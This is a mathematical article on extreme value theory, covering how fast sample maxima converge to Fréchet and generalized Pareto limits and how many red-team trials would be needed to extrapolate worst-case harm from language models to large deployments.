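# How fast extreme-value approximations converge for heavy-tailed harms, and whether finite red-team samples can bound the worst case

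## What does it mean to bound the worst case from red-team trials?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and especially with values larger than any yet observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate rare floods, and insurers use it to price cover against very large claims. Some AI researchers now apply it to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. A red team can make only a limited number of attempts, and the public will make far more.

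Suppose an evaluator has run 10,000 trials against a language model and scored each one for harm, and the developer expects the model to handle a billion queries. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so it would receive a billion in less than ten hours. Ten thousand trials is also more than usual. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. Even with these figures, the evaluator has to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000.

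### Severities and trials

The score of a trial is its *severity*, a number that is larger when the outcome is worse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge that gave each output one of five scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. That scale suits the paper's question of how often harmful outputs occur. To estimate how bad the worst output gets, the evaluator needs an open-ended scale, such as deaths or dollars lost, because once a single output has scored the maximum of 1, there is nothing left to extrapolate.

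A *trial* is one run of the testing procedure that yields one severity, or one pass/fail result. Evaluators have to state what counts as one run. Angell and colleagues separate the distribution of inputs that draw harmful outputs from the distribution of outputs a model generates for a given input. An evaluator who collects one answer to each of 10,000 prompts mostly samples inputs, while one who collects 10,000 answers to a single prompt samples only outputs. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always picked its most likely next word, 1.6% of the queries drew a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, 74% drew at least one. An evaluator might also count a tester's whole campaign as a single trial, so 10,000 attempts spread over 200 campaigns would make 200 trials.

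F(x) is the probability that a trial's severity is at most x, and the *tail function*, 1 - F(x), is the probability that it exceeds x. Most of the theory assumes that trials are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every trial comes from the same F and none affects another. Extrapolating to deployment also requires assuming that real users' queries come from that same F. Jones and colleagues explicitly make this assumption but acknowledge that deployment queries may be more likely to produce failures. Red teams that learn from their earlier attempts break the i.i.d. assumption.

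### Four things "worst case" can mean

In the most modest sense, bounding the worst case means bounding the *exceedance probability*, 1 - F(x), which is the probability that a harm exceeds a level x fixed in advance. Lawmakers have already set some of these levels. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill includes the condition that the harm arise from a single incident. This suits extreme-value theory better than a running total would, because the theory describes the size of individual large harms.

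If each use has probability p of exceeding the level, then N independent uses have probability 1 - (1 - p)^N of exceeding it at least once. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes one harmful output a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

We can also fix the probability and find the corresponding severity of harm. The severity that a single use exceeds with probability 1/N is called the *return level*, as in a hundred-year flood. It is a fixed but unknown number. Jones and colleagues define their main quantity in the same way, but for *elicitation probabilities* instead of severities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some specified behaviour.

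The largest severity in the next N uses, the *future maximum*, is random. Two deployments of the same model, each serving a billion queries, would have different maxima. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) describes how insurers have long worked with the distribution of this maximum under the name "probable maximum loss". The future maximum is easy to confuse with the return level, which Jones and colleagues use to forecast it, while noting that no forecast of a random maximum can be perfect. But the future maximum exceeds the return level with probability 1 - (1 - 1/N)^N, which is again about 63% when N is large. A developer who prepares for the once-in-a-billion harm and then serves a billion queries will more likely than not see something worse. To cut that chance to 5%, the developer would have to prepare for a severity exceeded only about once in 20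 billion uses.

Last, someone may mean the *worst possible harm*, the largest severity that any input could produce, whether or not anybody ever types it. No number of trials gives information about an input that the testing procedure never generates. An input that comes up once in a trillion queries has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in a billion-query deployment where users behave as the test assumed, but an attacker who searches for that input is not limited by how rarely it comes up in ordinary use. Extreme value theory is about the first three quantities, not this one. It can give an upper limit when the tail has an end point, but only for the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

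### The limit laws

The central limit theorem is the reason why averages of many different kinds of data follow the same bell curve. Maxima have a counterpart. Let M_n be the largest of n i.i.d. severities. As n grows M_n drifts upward, so subtract a suitable location b_n and divide by a suitable scale a_n. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko in 1943, established that if the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles down to any non-trivial limit, that limit belongs to one of three families:

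- The *Fréchet* law, when severities have no upper limit and the tail function falls like a power of x.
- The *Gumbel* law, when the tail falls faster than any power, as with the exponential and the normal distributions.
- The *Weibull* law, when severities have a ceiling and thin out towards it, as with a uniform distribution.

This condition can fail. For example, maxima on a five-point judge scale have no such limit because they concentrate at the top score.

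One formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, covers all three families. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, write it as

exp( -[1 + xi (x - mu)/sigma]^(-1/xi) ),

where mu sets the location, sigma the scale, and the *shape parameter* xi the weight of the tail. Positive xi is the Fréchet case and negative xi the Weibull case. As xi tends to 0 the formula turns into the Gumbel law.

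An exact Pareto tail has 1 - F(x) = x^(-alpha) for x above 1. The maximum of n independent trials, M_n, stays below a level only if every trial does, so its distribution function is F raised to the power n. Charpentier and Flachaire divide M_n by a_n = n^(1/alpha), with no shift in location. The probability that M_n is at most n^(1/alpha) x is then (1 - x^(-alpha)/n)^n, which tends to the Fréchet distribution function exp(-x^(-alpha)) as n grows.

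A second theorem, due to James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in the 1970s, uses more of the data. Instead of keeping only the maximum, the evaluator picks a high threshold u and keeps every severity above it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, state the result: under mild conditions, the amount by which a severity overshoots a high enough threshold approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*. The probability that the overshoot is more than x is about

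(1 + xi x/sigma)^(-1/xi),

or exp(-x/sigma) when xi is 0. The xi here is the same xi as in the law for maxima. When it is negative, the overshoot cannot be larger than -sigma/xi.

What makes this distribution useful for extrapolation is its stability. If overshoots above u follow it exactly, so do overshoots above any higher threshold, with the same xi and a scale that changes in a known way. The evaluator can therefore fit the curve where there are data and read it off where there are none. If a fraction q of trials exceeds u, the return level for N uses is

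u + (sigma/xi) [(N q)^xi - 1].

Everything in that expression except N comes from the 10,000 trials. N enters as a power, and the exponent is xi.

### What alpha means

Statisticians call a tail *heavy* when it falls more slowly than every exponential curve. This broad class includes the lognormal distribution, whose maxima follow the Gumbel law in the limit. The Fréchet law applies to a narrower class, *Pareto-type* tails, which behave like C x^(-alpha) for large x, up to a factor that varies more slowly than any power. The exponent alpha is the *tail index*, and xi = 1/alpha. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. Doubling the severity divides the probability of exceeding it by 8 when alpha is 3, but only by 2 when alpha is 1.

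Charpentier and Flachaire show that under an exact Pareto tail starting at u, the return level for N uses is u N^(1/alpha). The typical maximum of N trials grows at the same rate. The table gives this growth for a thousandfold increase in trials and for the evaluator's increase from 10,000 to a billion.

| alpha | xi | Typical maximum, 1,000 times more trials | Typical maximum, 100,000 times more trials | Mean | Variance |
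|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 10 times larger | 46 times larger | finite | finite |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 100 times larger | about 2,150 times larger | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 times larger | 100,000 times larger | infinite | infinite |

For comparison, if severities were exponential with mean 1, the typical maximum would only slightly more than double, from about 9 over 10,000 trials to about 21 over a billion.

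The last two columns follow from integrating the tail function. The mean of a positive severity is the integral of 1 - F(x), and the integral of x^(-alpha) out to infinity converges only when alpha is above 1. The mean square is the integral of 2x(1 - F(x)), which for a Pareto tail converges only when alpha is above 2. So with alpha at 1 or below, the mean is infinite and a sample average never converges to a finite value, however many trials are run. With alpha at 2 or below, the variance is infinite and the usual error bars on an average are no longer justified. Even when the mean is finite, severities beyond a threshold can average far above it. Charpentier and Flachaire give that average as alpha/(alpha - 1) times the threshold, which for alpha = 1.5 is three times the threshold, whatever threshold is chosen.

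A small alpha also widens the range of likely future maximums. Under the Fréchet law with alpha = 1.5, the maximum falls between about 0.5 and 7 times the return level in 90% of deployments. That spread would remain even if the evaluator knew F perfectly.

Alpha depends on the scale used to measure a harm as well as on the harm itself. If losses in dollars have an exact Pareto tail, their logarithms have an exponential tail, so an evaluator who scores incidents in dollars will find a positive xi, while one who scores the same incidents in log dollars will find that xi is zero. Both are right, and their true return levels agree once they convert the units. But saying that a harm "is heavy-tailed" means little without knowing how it was measured.

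### Approximation error and estimation error

An extrapolation from the 10,000 trials can be wrong for two reasons. The evaluator has to estimate the limit law's parameters from a finite sample, which introduces *estimation error*. There is also *approximation error*, because the true distribution still differs from the limit law at any finite threshold or number of trials.

Estimation error is easier to quantify. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds exactly, with xi = 2/3, and the evaluator keeps the worst 5% of trials, there are 500 exceedances. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) relies on the standard result that the fitted xi has a standard error of about (1 + xi) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. Here that is 0.075, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.81. With sigma held fixed, the return-level formula for a billion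 uses gives more than a hundred times as much harm at the upper end of this interval as at the lower end.

The normal distribution illustrates approximation error. Its exceedances have xi = 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison, in their review of threshold choice, note that convergence is so slow that the shape is negative in practice. An evaluator with normal severities would therefore fit a negative xi and infer a ceiling on harm where none exists, even with hardly any estimation error. Belzile and Davison are not especially alarmed by this, because a fitted shape that differs from the limiting one can extrapolate better over the range that matters in practice, though how far it can be trusted depends on the application. Their view is reasonable for levels somewhat beyond the data, but less reassuring when the target lies a factor of 100,000 further out.

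Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. In their paper on maxima, Belzile and Davison divide data into equal blocks, keep the largest value in each, and study how long the blocks should be. Longer blocks make the limit law more accurate but leave fewer maxima to fit. They fitted 921 daily wind-gust readings from a station in Southern California, where the record was 92 miles per hour. With one-day blocks, the fitted curve put the fifty-year maximum far above that record. With blocks longer than two days, the curves gave more moderate estimates that roughly agreed. An evaluator with 10,000 trials could divide them into 100 blocks of 100 or 10 blocks of 1,000, and would face the same tradeoff when choosing a threshold.

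The usual confidence interval covers only estimation error, because its derivation assumes that the fitted family is correct. Running more trials does not necessarily reduce the error from a mismatch between the true tail and the fitted curve. If an evaluator always keeps the worst 5% of results, going from 10,000 trials to a million raises the number of exceedances from 500 to 50,000 and makes the interval for xi ten times narrower. But the threshold stays at the same severity, so the mismatch does not shrink. To reduce both errors, the evaluator has to keep a smaller and smaller fraction of the results as trials accumulate. How small depends on how quickly the tail approaches its limiting form.

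## How fast do sample maxima approach their limiting law?

Under broad conditions, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the central limit theorem's normal approximation, for an average of n observations, at the order of 1/√n. Sample maxima have no such general guarantee. Gomes (2020), in *Revisiting Rates of Convergence and Penultimate Approximations for Extremes*, explains that their rate of convergence depends strongly on the tail of F and on the constants that rescale the maximum, and that it can be rather slow. For most textbook Pareto-type tails, though, a short calculation gives the rate.

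The *Kolmogorov distance* measures the error of the Fréchet approximation. It is the largest gap, over all x, between the Fréchet distribution function Phi(x) = exp(-x^(-alpha)) and the true probability that the rescaled maximum is at most x. If the distance is 0.04, the Fréchet law gives the probability that the maximum stays below any given level to within four percentage points.

### The second-order condition

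A tail is Pareto-type with index alpha when the ratio (1 - F(tx))/(1 - F(t)) tends to x^(-alpha) as t grows, for every positive x. That is enough for maxima to have a Fréchet limit, but it gives no speed. A *second-order condition* describes how the remaining gap closes. Mansanarez, Poly and Swan (2025), in *Stein's method for Fréchet approximation*, write it with a function A(t) that tends to zero without changing sign, and a number rho that is zero or negative. As t grows,

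[(1 - F(tx))/(1 - F(t)) - x^(-alpha)] / A(t) tends to x^(-alpha) (x^rho - 1)/rho.

A(t) measures how far the tail is from an exact Pareto tail at severity t, and rho is the power at which that difference shrinks. When rho is 0, log x replaces the last fraction.

The most useful tails of this kind have the form

1 - F(x) = C x^(-alpha) (1 + D x^(-beta))

for large x, possibly with further terms that die away faster. Charpentier and Flachaire trace this class to a 1982 paper by the statistician Peter Hall, and count the Burr, Student, Fréchet and Cauchy distributions among its members. C sets the scale, and D, which can have either sign, sets the size of the departure. The *second-order exponent* beta says how fast the departure dies away. When severity grows a hundredfold, the departure shrinks by a factor of 10,000 if beta is 2, but only by a factor of 10 if beta is 0.5. Putting this tail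 into the condition above gives rho = -beta and A(t) = -beta D t^(-beta), to leading order.

A mixture of two exact Pareto distributions also belongs to the class, with beta equal to the difference between their tail indices. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, one with tail index 1.5 and the other with tail index 2. The heavier tail dominates at extreme values, so alpha is 1.5 and beta is 0.5. The closer the two indices are, the more slowly the effect of the lighter-tailed failures on the maximum fades as the sample grows.

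### Two sources of error

As before, M_n is at most a_n x with probability F(a_n x)^n. Take a_n = (Cn)^(1/alpha), which makes C a_n^(-alpha) equal to 1/n. Substituting a_n x into the tail function gives

p = 1 - F(a_n x) = (1/n) x^(-alpha) [1 + D (Cn)^(-beta/alpha) x^(-beta)].

Next, write F(a_n x)^n as exp(n log(1 - p)) and expand the logarithm, log(1 - p) = -p - p^2/2 - ... Keeping the largest terms,

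n log(1 - p) ≈ -x^(-alpha) - D (Cn)^(-beta/alpha) x^(-alpha-beta) - x^(-2 alpha)/(2n).

The first term on the right, by itself, would give exactly the Fréchet law. The other two are small when n is large, and the exponential of a small number is about 1 plus that number. So

F(a_n x)^n - Phi(x) ≈ -Phi(x) [D (Cn)^(-beta/alpha) x^(-alpha-beta) + x^(-2 alpha)/(2n)].

The term with D comes from the shape of the tail and vanishes if the tail is exactly Pareto. The term with 1/(2n) comes from taking the maximum of finitely many trials, because (1 - y/n)^n only approximates e^(-y). The error shrinks at the rate of the slower term, which is n to the power -min(beta/alpha, 1). It therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/n, however quickly the tail approaches a Pareto form, except in special cases where the two terms cancel.

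When beta is fixed, a heavier tail (a smaller alpha) speeds up convergence. The typical maximum grows like n^(1/alpha), so a sample from a heavier tail reaches further out, where the departure from a Pareto tail is smaller. At the typical maximum, this departure has size (n^(1/alpha))^(-beta) = n^(-beta/alpha).

The same expansion gives the constants. With y = x^(-alpha), the shape term has size |D| (Cn)^(-beta/alpha) y^(1+beta/alpha) e^(-y), which is largest at y = 1 + beta/alpha. The other term, y^2 e^(-y)/(2n), is largest at y = 2, where it equals 2e^(-2)/n, or about 0.27/n.

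Smith (1982) derived rates of convergence for maxima by a closely related route. Bartholmé and Swan (2013) restate the argument in *Rates of convergence towards the Fréchet distribution*, using the function L(t) = -t^alpha log F(t). If L(tx)/L(t) differs from 1 by order g(t), then under some further conditions the Kolmogorov distance is at most of order g(a_n). For Hall's class, L(t) is approximately C(1 + D t^(-beta) + C t^(-alpha)/2), which has a term for each source of error. In *Second-order regular variation and rates of convergence in extreme-value theory*, Resnick and de Haan (1996) derived rates from the second-order parameters for both the Kolmogorov distance and the stricter *total variation distance*, which is the largest error in the probability of any event.

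### Pareto, Cauchy, Burr and logarithmic tails

For an exact Pareto tail, D is 0 and only the second term remains. Mansanarez and colleagues accordingly list the Kolmogorov distance as approaching 2e^(-2)/n for large n. Bartholmé and Swan also prove an upper bound of 2e^(-1)/(n - 1) that holds for every n above 1. At 10,000 trials, this bound guarantees an error below 0.0001, so an evaluator who somehow knew that the tail was exactly Pareto could ignore approximation error.

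Maxima of Cauchy samples converge just as fast, although the distribution is not exactly Pareto. Its tail function is 1/(pi x) plus a correction of order x^(-3), so alpha is 1, beta is 2, and the shape term shrinks like n^(-2). The 1/n term therefore dominates the error, again with the constant 2e^(-2). Mansanarez and colleagues also derive a guaranteed bound of 25/n for this case using Stein's method, a technique for bounding the distance between two distributions. This bound is roughly ninety times the limiting error, which shows that a guarantee for a fixed n can have the right rate and still greatly overstate the error.

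In the *Burr XII* distribution the shape of the tail takes over. Its tail function is (1 + x^c)^(-tau), which for large x is

x^(-c tau) (1 - tau x^(-c) + ...).

So alpha is c times tau and beta is c, which makes beta/alpha equal to 1/tau. When tau is above 1, the rate is n^(-1/tau). Running a thousand times more trials makes the error ten times smaller if tau = 3, but only halves it if tau = 10. D is negative here, so the Fréchet law, scaled by (Cn)^(1/alpha), gives maxima that are too large. For tau = 3, the leading error is about 1.2 n^(-1/3), and the Stein bound is about 3.6 n^(-1/3).

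Mansanarez and colleagues list the generalized Pareto distribution, for xi between 0 and 1, among the cases with rate 1/n, in a table that rescales maxima without shifting them. But a generalized Pareto distribution that starts at zero is, up to scale, a Burr distribution with c = 1 and tau = 1/xi, and their own Burr calculation gives it the slower rate n^(-xi). The faster rate is right only if the evaluator subtracts a suitable constant from the maximum, which turns the distribution into an exact Pareto. More generally, the choice of where the harm scale starts can change the rate, because adding a constant to every severity creates a correction with beta = 1, and subtracting the constant removes it.

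For some tails, sample maxima converge more slowly than any power of n. Mansanarez and colleagues include the tail function x^(-alpha)/(1 + log x), whose logarithmic factor does not converge to a constant. When alpha = 1 and the maximum is scaled by n/log n, as they do, the error is of order (log log n)/log n. Direct calculation gives an error of about 0.068 for a thousand trials, 0.051 for a million and 0.041 for a billion. Part of this error comes from the crude scale. If the evaluator divides by the exact return level for n uses instead, the order improves to 1/log n and the three errors fall to 0.038, 0.020 and 0.014. Even then, a millionfold increase in trials reduces the error by less than a factor of three.

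### Why there is no universal rate

Since beta/alpha can be any positive number, no single power of n gives the convergence rate for all Pareto-type tails, and none gives it for the logarithmic tail. Rates vary just as much for other limit laws. According to *Convergence rate of extremes for the general error distribution*, Jack Hall and Jon Wellner found in 1979 that maxima of exponential variables converge to their Gumbel limit at a rate of 1/n, while Peter Hall showed in the same year that 1/log n is the best possible rate for normal variables.

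Rootzen (1984), in *Attainable Rates of Convergence of Maxima*, proved that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and therefore slower than logarithmic. For any sequence of errors that tends to zero, some distribution has maxima that converge but with an error larger than that sequence for all large n. The construction starts from an exponential distribution and puts a small jump at each whole number. Because the limit law is continuous, no rescaling can remove the error these jumps cause, and their sizes can shrink as slowly as one likes. Rootzen's example has a Gumbel limit, but exponentiating the variable gives a Pareto-type tail with alpha = 1 and the same jumps, so convergence to a Fréchet limit can also be arbitrarily slow.

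Rootzen also showed that convergence can be exponentially fast, an exception to the 1/n ceiling. Suppose severities follow the Fréchet law. Their tail function, 1 - exp(-x^(-alpha)), expands to x^(-alpha) (1 - x^(-alpha)/2 + ...), so beta equals alpha, C is 1 and D is -1/2. The two error terms are the same size with opposite signs, so they cancel. All later terms cancel too, and the maximum of n trials follows the Fréchet law exactly for every n. If F agrees with the Fréchet law only above some severity, the error comes from samples in which every trial falls below that severity, and the chance of such a sample shrinks exponentially with n. Rootzen proved that if convergence is faster than exponential, the error must be zero throughout. These exceptions require the tail to match the limit law exactly. The log-logistic distribution, with tail 1/(1 + x^alpha), also has beta equal to alpha,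 but its D is -1, so the terms cancel only partly and the error is again 2e^(-2)/n.

Finally, a tail may have no second-order parameter at all. Mansanarez and colleagues build one by rearranging the probability in a Pareto density inside each interval between whole numbers, so that the first half holds three times as much as the second. The tail function still behaves like x^(-alpha), and maxima still converge to the Fréchet law, but no choice of A(t) satisfies the second-order condition. The error is still at most of order n^(-1/alpha) or 1/n, whichever is larger, because the tail function differs from x^(-alpha) by a relative amount of at most about alpha/x. Harms counted in whole numbers, such as deaths, are similarly lumpy. If the underlying severities followed a Pareto law with alpha = 1.5, rounding them to whole numbers could by itself slow convergence from 1/n to n^(-2/3).

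### An example with alpha = 1.5 and beta = 0.5

Suppose severities have the tail function

1 - F(x) = x^(-1.5) + x^(-2), for x above about 1.49.

The distribution starts where the right-hand side equals 1, at about x = 1.49. It is the mixture of two failure modes described earlier, in which 55% of trials draw from a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 and 45% from one with index 2, both starting at that point. Factoring out x^(-1.5) gives x^(-1.5) (1 + x^(-0.5)), so C and D are both 1, alpha is 1.5, beta is 0.5 and the rate is n^(-1/3).

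The shape term, n^(-1/3) y^(4/3) e^(-y), is largest at y = 4/3, where y^(4/3) e^(-y) is about 0.387. The leading error is therefore 0.39 n^(-1/3), which is 0.039 for a thousand trials and 0.0039 for a million. Computing F(a_n x)^n exactly gives a largest gap of 0.036 for a thousand trials and 0.0038 for a million, so the leading term is accurate to within about 7% at a thousand trials. An exact Pareto tail would have an error of only 0.00027 at that sample size.

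When n is 1,000, a_n is a severity of 100. The Fréchet law gives a 26.4% chance that the largest of the thousand severities is below about 83, while the true chance is 22.7%. Because D is positive, the real tail is heavier than its limiting form at every finite severity, so the Fréchet law with this scale slightly understates the chance of large maxima.

The Kolmogorov distance mostly reflects errors about ordinary maxima like that one. The *relative* error is smaller far out in the upper tail. For example, when the Fréchet law gives a 1% probability that the maximum of a thousand trials exceeds some level, the true probability is 1.02%. This comparison assumes that the evaluator knows alpha and C. But the evaluator has to estimate them from severities at which the lighter-tailed failures still contribute, and an error in alpha has a larger effect the further the evaluator extrapolates.

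### What beta and rho mean in different papers

Authors use the same letters for different exponents, and confusing them gives the wrong rate. In Charpentier and Flachaire's formula for Hall's class, beta is an absolute exponent, meaning that the departure shrinks like x^(-beta) as the severity x grows. The speed at which maxima converge depends on the relative exponent beta/alpha, which is a power of the number of trials. In the example above, beta is 0.5 and beta/alpha is 1/3.

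The parameter rho has the same ambiguity with a minus sign. Charpentier and Flachaire, like Mansanarez and colleagues, define it from the tail function, which makes it -beta. Many statisticians work instead with the quantile function U(t), which is the return level for t uses. Inverting the tail function gives

U(t) ≈ (Ct)^(1/alpha) [1 + (D/alpha) (Ct)^(-beta/alpha)],

so a rho defined from U is -beta/alpha. *Estimation of the Adjusted Standard-deviatile for Extreme Risks* (2024) quotes the theorem that connects the two: if the quantile function has second-order parameter rho, the tail function has rho/gamma, where gamma is 1/alpha. Dividing -1/3 by 2/3 does give -0.5. Someone who found rho = -0.5 in a paper about tail functions and took it for the quantile version would expect an error of order n^(-1/2) where the truth is n^(-1/3). At a million trials that is a tenfold mistake.

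One variant of the quantile function builds the 1/n ceiling on the convergence rate into its definition. In *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, Neves and Xu (2025) replace 1 - F with -log F before inverting, because the distribution of a maximum is a power of F. For an exact Pareto tail, the ordinary quantile function has no second-order term, but theirs has one with second-order parameter rho = -1. They later describe a class of distributions for block maxima in which rho ranges only from -1 to 0.

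Location shifts cause another discrepancy. *A Note on Second Order Conditions in Extreme Value Theory* (Fraga Alves, Gomes and colleagues, 2007) uses two second-order parameters, one for heavy tails only and a general one for all tails, whose condition is unaffected by shifts. The two usually agree for heavy tails, but they can differ when a shift would absorb the leading correction, which is the case beta = 1. For the Fréchet law with alpha = 1, the heavy-tail parameter is -1 and the general one is -2. In the running example both are -1/3, so shifting the severity scale will not improve the convergence rate.

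### Penultimate approximations

A *penultimate approximation* may describe the maximum of n trials better than the Fréchet law with the limiting alpha. It uses an extreme value distribution whose shape changes with n and reaches the limiting shape only as n goes to infinity. Fisher and Tippett proposed one for normal variables in 1928, using a Weibull law with a slightly negative xi in place of the Gumbel limit.

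Lognormal severities are more worrying for anyone studying harm. Their maxima also have a Gumbel limit, but for the standard lognormal the penultimate xi is about 0.28 for maxima of 30 trials and still about 0.21 for maxima of 1,000. An evaluator could easily mistake such data for a Pareto-type tail with an alpha between 3 and 5.

To see when a changing shape helps, consider the logarithmic case again. Fraga Alves and colleagues work through the quantile function U(t) = t^gamma (1 + log t). Going from t to tx increases log U by about

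gamma log x + (log x)/(1 + log t).

The second piece has the same form as the first, so it acts like an addition of 1/(1 + log t) to gamma that shrinks as t grows. Letting the shape vary with t accounts for this addition and reduces the error from order 1/log t to order 1/(log t)^2. At t equal to a million, ignoring constants, the error falls from about 0.07 to 0.005.

A penultimate approximation does not improve the convergence rate when the correction is power-type. In the running example, the tail's departure from its limit is proportional to y^(1/3), which is roughly 1 + (log y)/3 near y = 1. Adjusting the scale can absorb the constant and adjusting the shape can absorb the logarithm, but the remaining curvature still shrinks only like n^(-1/3). Gomes reports the general result, from joint work with Laurens de Haan, that a penultimate approximation improves the rate only when rho is 0.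 In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Approximation by Penultimate Extreme Value Distributions* (1998), de Haan called the cases that benefit "rather restricted" and the possible improvement "not spectacular".

One approximation can have a much smaller error constant than another and still converge at the same rate. The table gives the largest error for the running example under three approximations. The first scales by n^(2/3) and sets alpha to 1.5. The second keeps that alpha but scales by the exact return level for n uses. The third also scales by the return level, but sets alpha to the slope of the tail there on a log-log plot, which is 1.544 for a thousand trials and 1.505 for a million.

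| Approximation | Error, 1,000 trials | Error, 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, simple scale | 0.036 | 0.0038 |
| Fréchet, exact return level as scale | 0.0066 | 0.00073 |
| Penultimate, alpha changes with n | 0.0017 | 0.00021 |

In every row, a thousand times more trials reduces the error by a factor of only about eight to ten, consistent with the rate n^(-1/3). But the penultimate law at a thousand trials is more accurate than the simple Fréchet law at a million. This partly supports Gomes's view that penultimate models are worth using when n is large but fixed.

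The improvement holds when the shape matches the number of trials over which each maximum is taken. If an evaluator estimated alpha = 1.544 from maxima of a thousand trials and used it to extrapolate to a million trials, the return level would be about 7% too low, because the tail is heavier at a million. Extrapolating from the same starting point with the limiting value of 1.5 would give a return level about 6% too high.

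## How many trials does an extrapolation need?

The error of the Fréchet approximation shrinks like n^(-beta/alpha), and an evaluator can invert this rate to find how many trials a given accuracy takes. Write r for beta/alpha. When r is below 1, the shape of the tail dominates the error, and its largest value is about K |D| (Cn)^(-r), with K = (1 + r)^(1 + r) e^(-(1 + r)). K always lies between 0.37 and 0.54. Solving for n gives

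n = (1/C) (K |D| / error)^(1/r).

The exponent 1/r is the main reason the required n is so large. In the running example, with alpha = 1.5, beta = 0.5 and C = D = 1, K is 0.387, so an error of 0.01 takes 38.7^3, or about 58,000 trials. If r were 1/10 instead of 1/3, K would hardly change, but the same error would take about 37^10, or roughly 5 × 10^15 trials. D is raised to the same power, so doubling it multiplies the required n by 8 when r is 1/3 and by 1,024 when r is 1/10.

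### Why one block is not enough

The n in this formula is the size of a single block, and the evaluator keeps only the largest severity from each block. A red team that ran a single block of 58,000 trials would therefore have only one maximum, and nobody can fit a distribution to one observation. In *Maximum likelihood estimation for the Fréchet distribution based on block maxima*, Bücher and Segers (2015) require both the block size and the number of blocks to grow. They show that the standard deviation of the fitted alpha is then about 0.78 alpha divided by the square root of the number of blocks. To reduce this to 5% of alpha, the evaluator needs 243 blocks.

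In the table, C = D = 1 except in the first row, where D = 0. The last column is 243 times the block size for an error of 0.01.

| beta/alpha | Block size, error 0.01 | Block size, error 0.001 | Total trials, 243 blocks at error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Pareto | 27 | 270 | 6,600 |
| 1/2 | 1,700 | 170,000 | 410,000 |
| 1/3 | 58,000 | 58 million | 14 million |
| 1/4 | 2.1 million | 21 billion | 500 million |
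| 1/10 | 5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^18 |

An evaluator with 10,000 trials could meet this standard only in the first row.

The other rows are somewhat pessimistic because they use the simple scale (Cn)^(1/alpha). If the evaluator in the running example scales by the exact return level instead, the error falls to 0.01 with blocks of only about 300 trials. Fitting to many maxima would give a similar scale. The fitted curve would describe maxima over 300 trials well, but its alpha would still be too high for extrapolating to a billion trials. With 100 blocks of 100 trials, the fitted alpha is too high by about 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, according to the formulas of Bücher and Segers.

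The best block length depends on the tail. Neves and Xu simulated 10,000 observations from an exact Pareto distribution and found that the usual fit to block maxima was most accurate with short blocks and many maxima. This is expected, because with an exact Pareto tail there is hardly any approximation error for longer blocks to remove. For other tails, the tradeoff between approximation error and sampling error is easiest to work out for threshold exceedances.

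### The Hill estimator

Let X_1, X_2 and so on be the severities in decreasing order. For a chosen number k, the *Hill estimator* is the average of log(X_i/X_(k+1)) over the k largest severities. It estimates 1/alpha because, if the tail is exactly Pareto above a threshold u, log(X/u) for an exceedance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/alpha. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so the Hill estimator has standard deviation 1/(alpha sqrt(k)).

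For a tail in Hall's class, C x^(-alpha) (1 + D x^(-beta)), the mean of log(X/u) is

[1/alpha + D u^(-beta)/(alpha + beta)] / [1 + D u^(-beta)],

which is approximately

1/alpha - D beta u^(-beta) / [alpha (alpha + beta)].

The second term is the bias, which shrinks as the threshold u rises. But fewer severities then exceed u, about C n u^(-alpha), so the variance grows. It is roughly u^alpha/(alpha^2 C n). The technical note *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* adds this variance to the squared bias and finds the u that minimises the sum.

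With 10,000 trials from the running example, the formula gives a threshold of about 11 and a k of about 270. The formula keeps only leading terms, and an exact calculation puts the best k nearer 500. The typical error there is only about 5% smaller than at 270, so the choice within this range matters little for estimating alpha. Neither k removes the bias. In the leading-order formula, the squared bias at the optimum is alpha/(2 beta) times the variance, or 1.5 times the variance in this example.

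By the note's formulas, for this alpha and beta and at the same threshold, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood gives an estimate of xi with a bias about 0.42 times the size of the Hill estimator's, but a standard deviation 2.5 times as large. If each method used its own best threshold, the mean squared error of the generalized Pareto fit would be about 27% lower, but it would fall at the same rate as the trials accumulate.

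Block maxima do not solve this problem in general either. Bücher and Segers compared their block-maxima estimator with the Hill estimator on simulated samples of 1,000 independent observations. The Hill estimator was more accurate for Pareto data, while the block-maxima estimator was more accurate for Fréchet and Cauchy data.

### The best attainable rate

The squared bias is proportional to u^(-2 beta), and the variance to u^alpha/n. They balance when u grows like n^(1/(alpha + 2 beta)), and the error in 1/alpha then shrinks like

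n^(-beta/(2 beta + alpha)).

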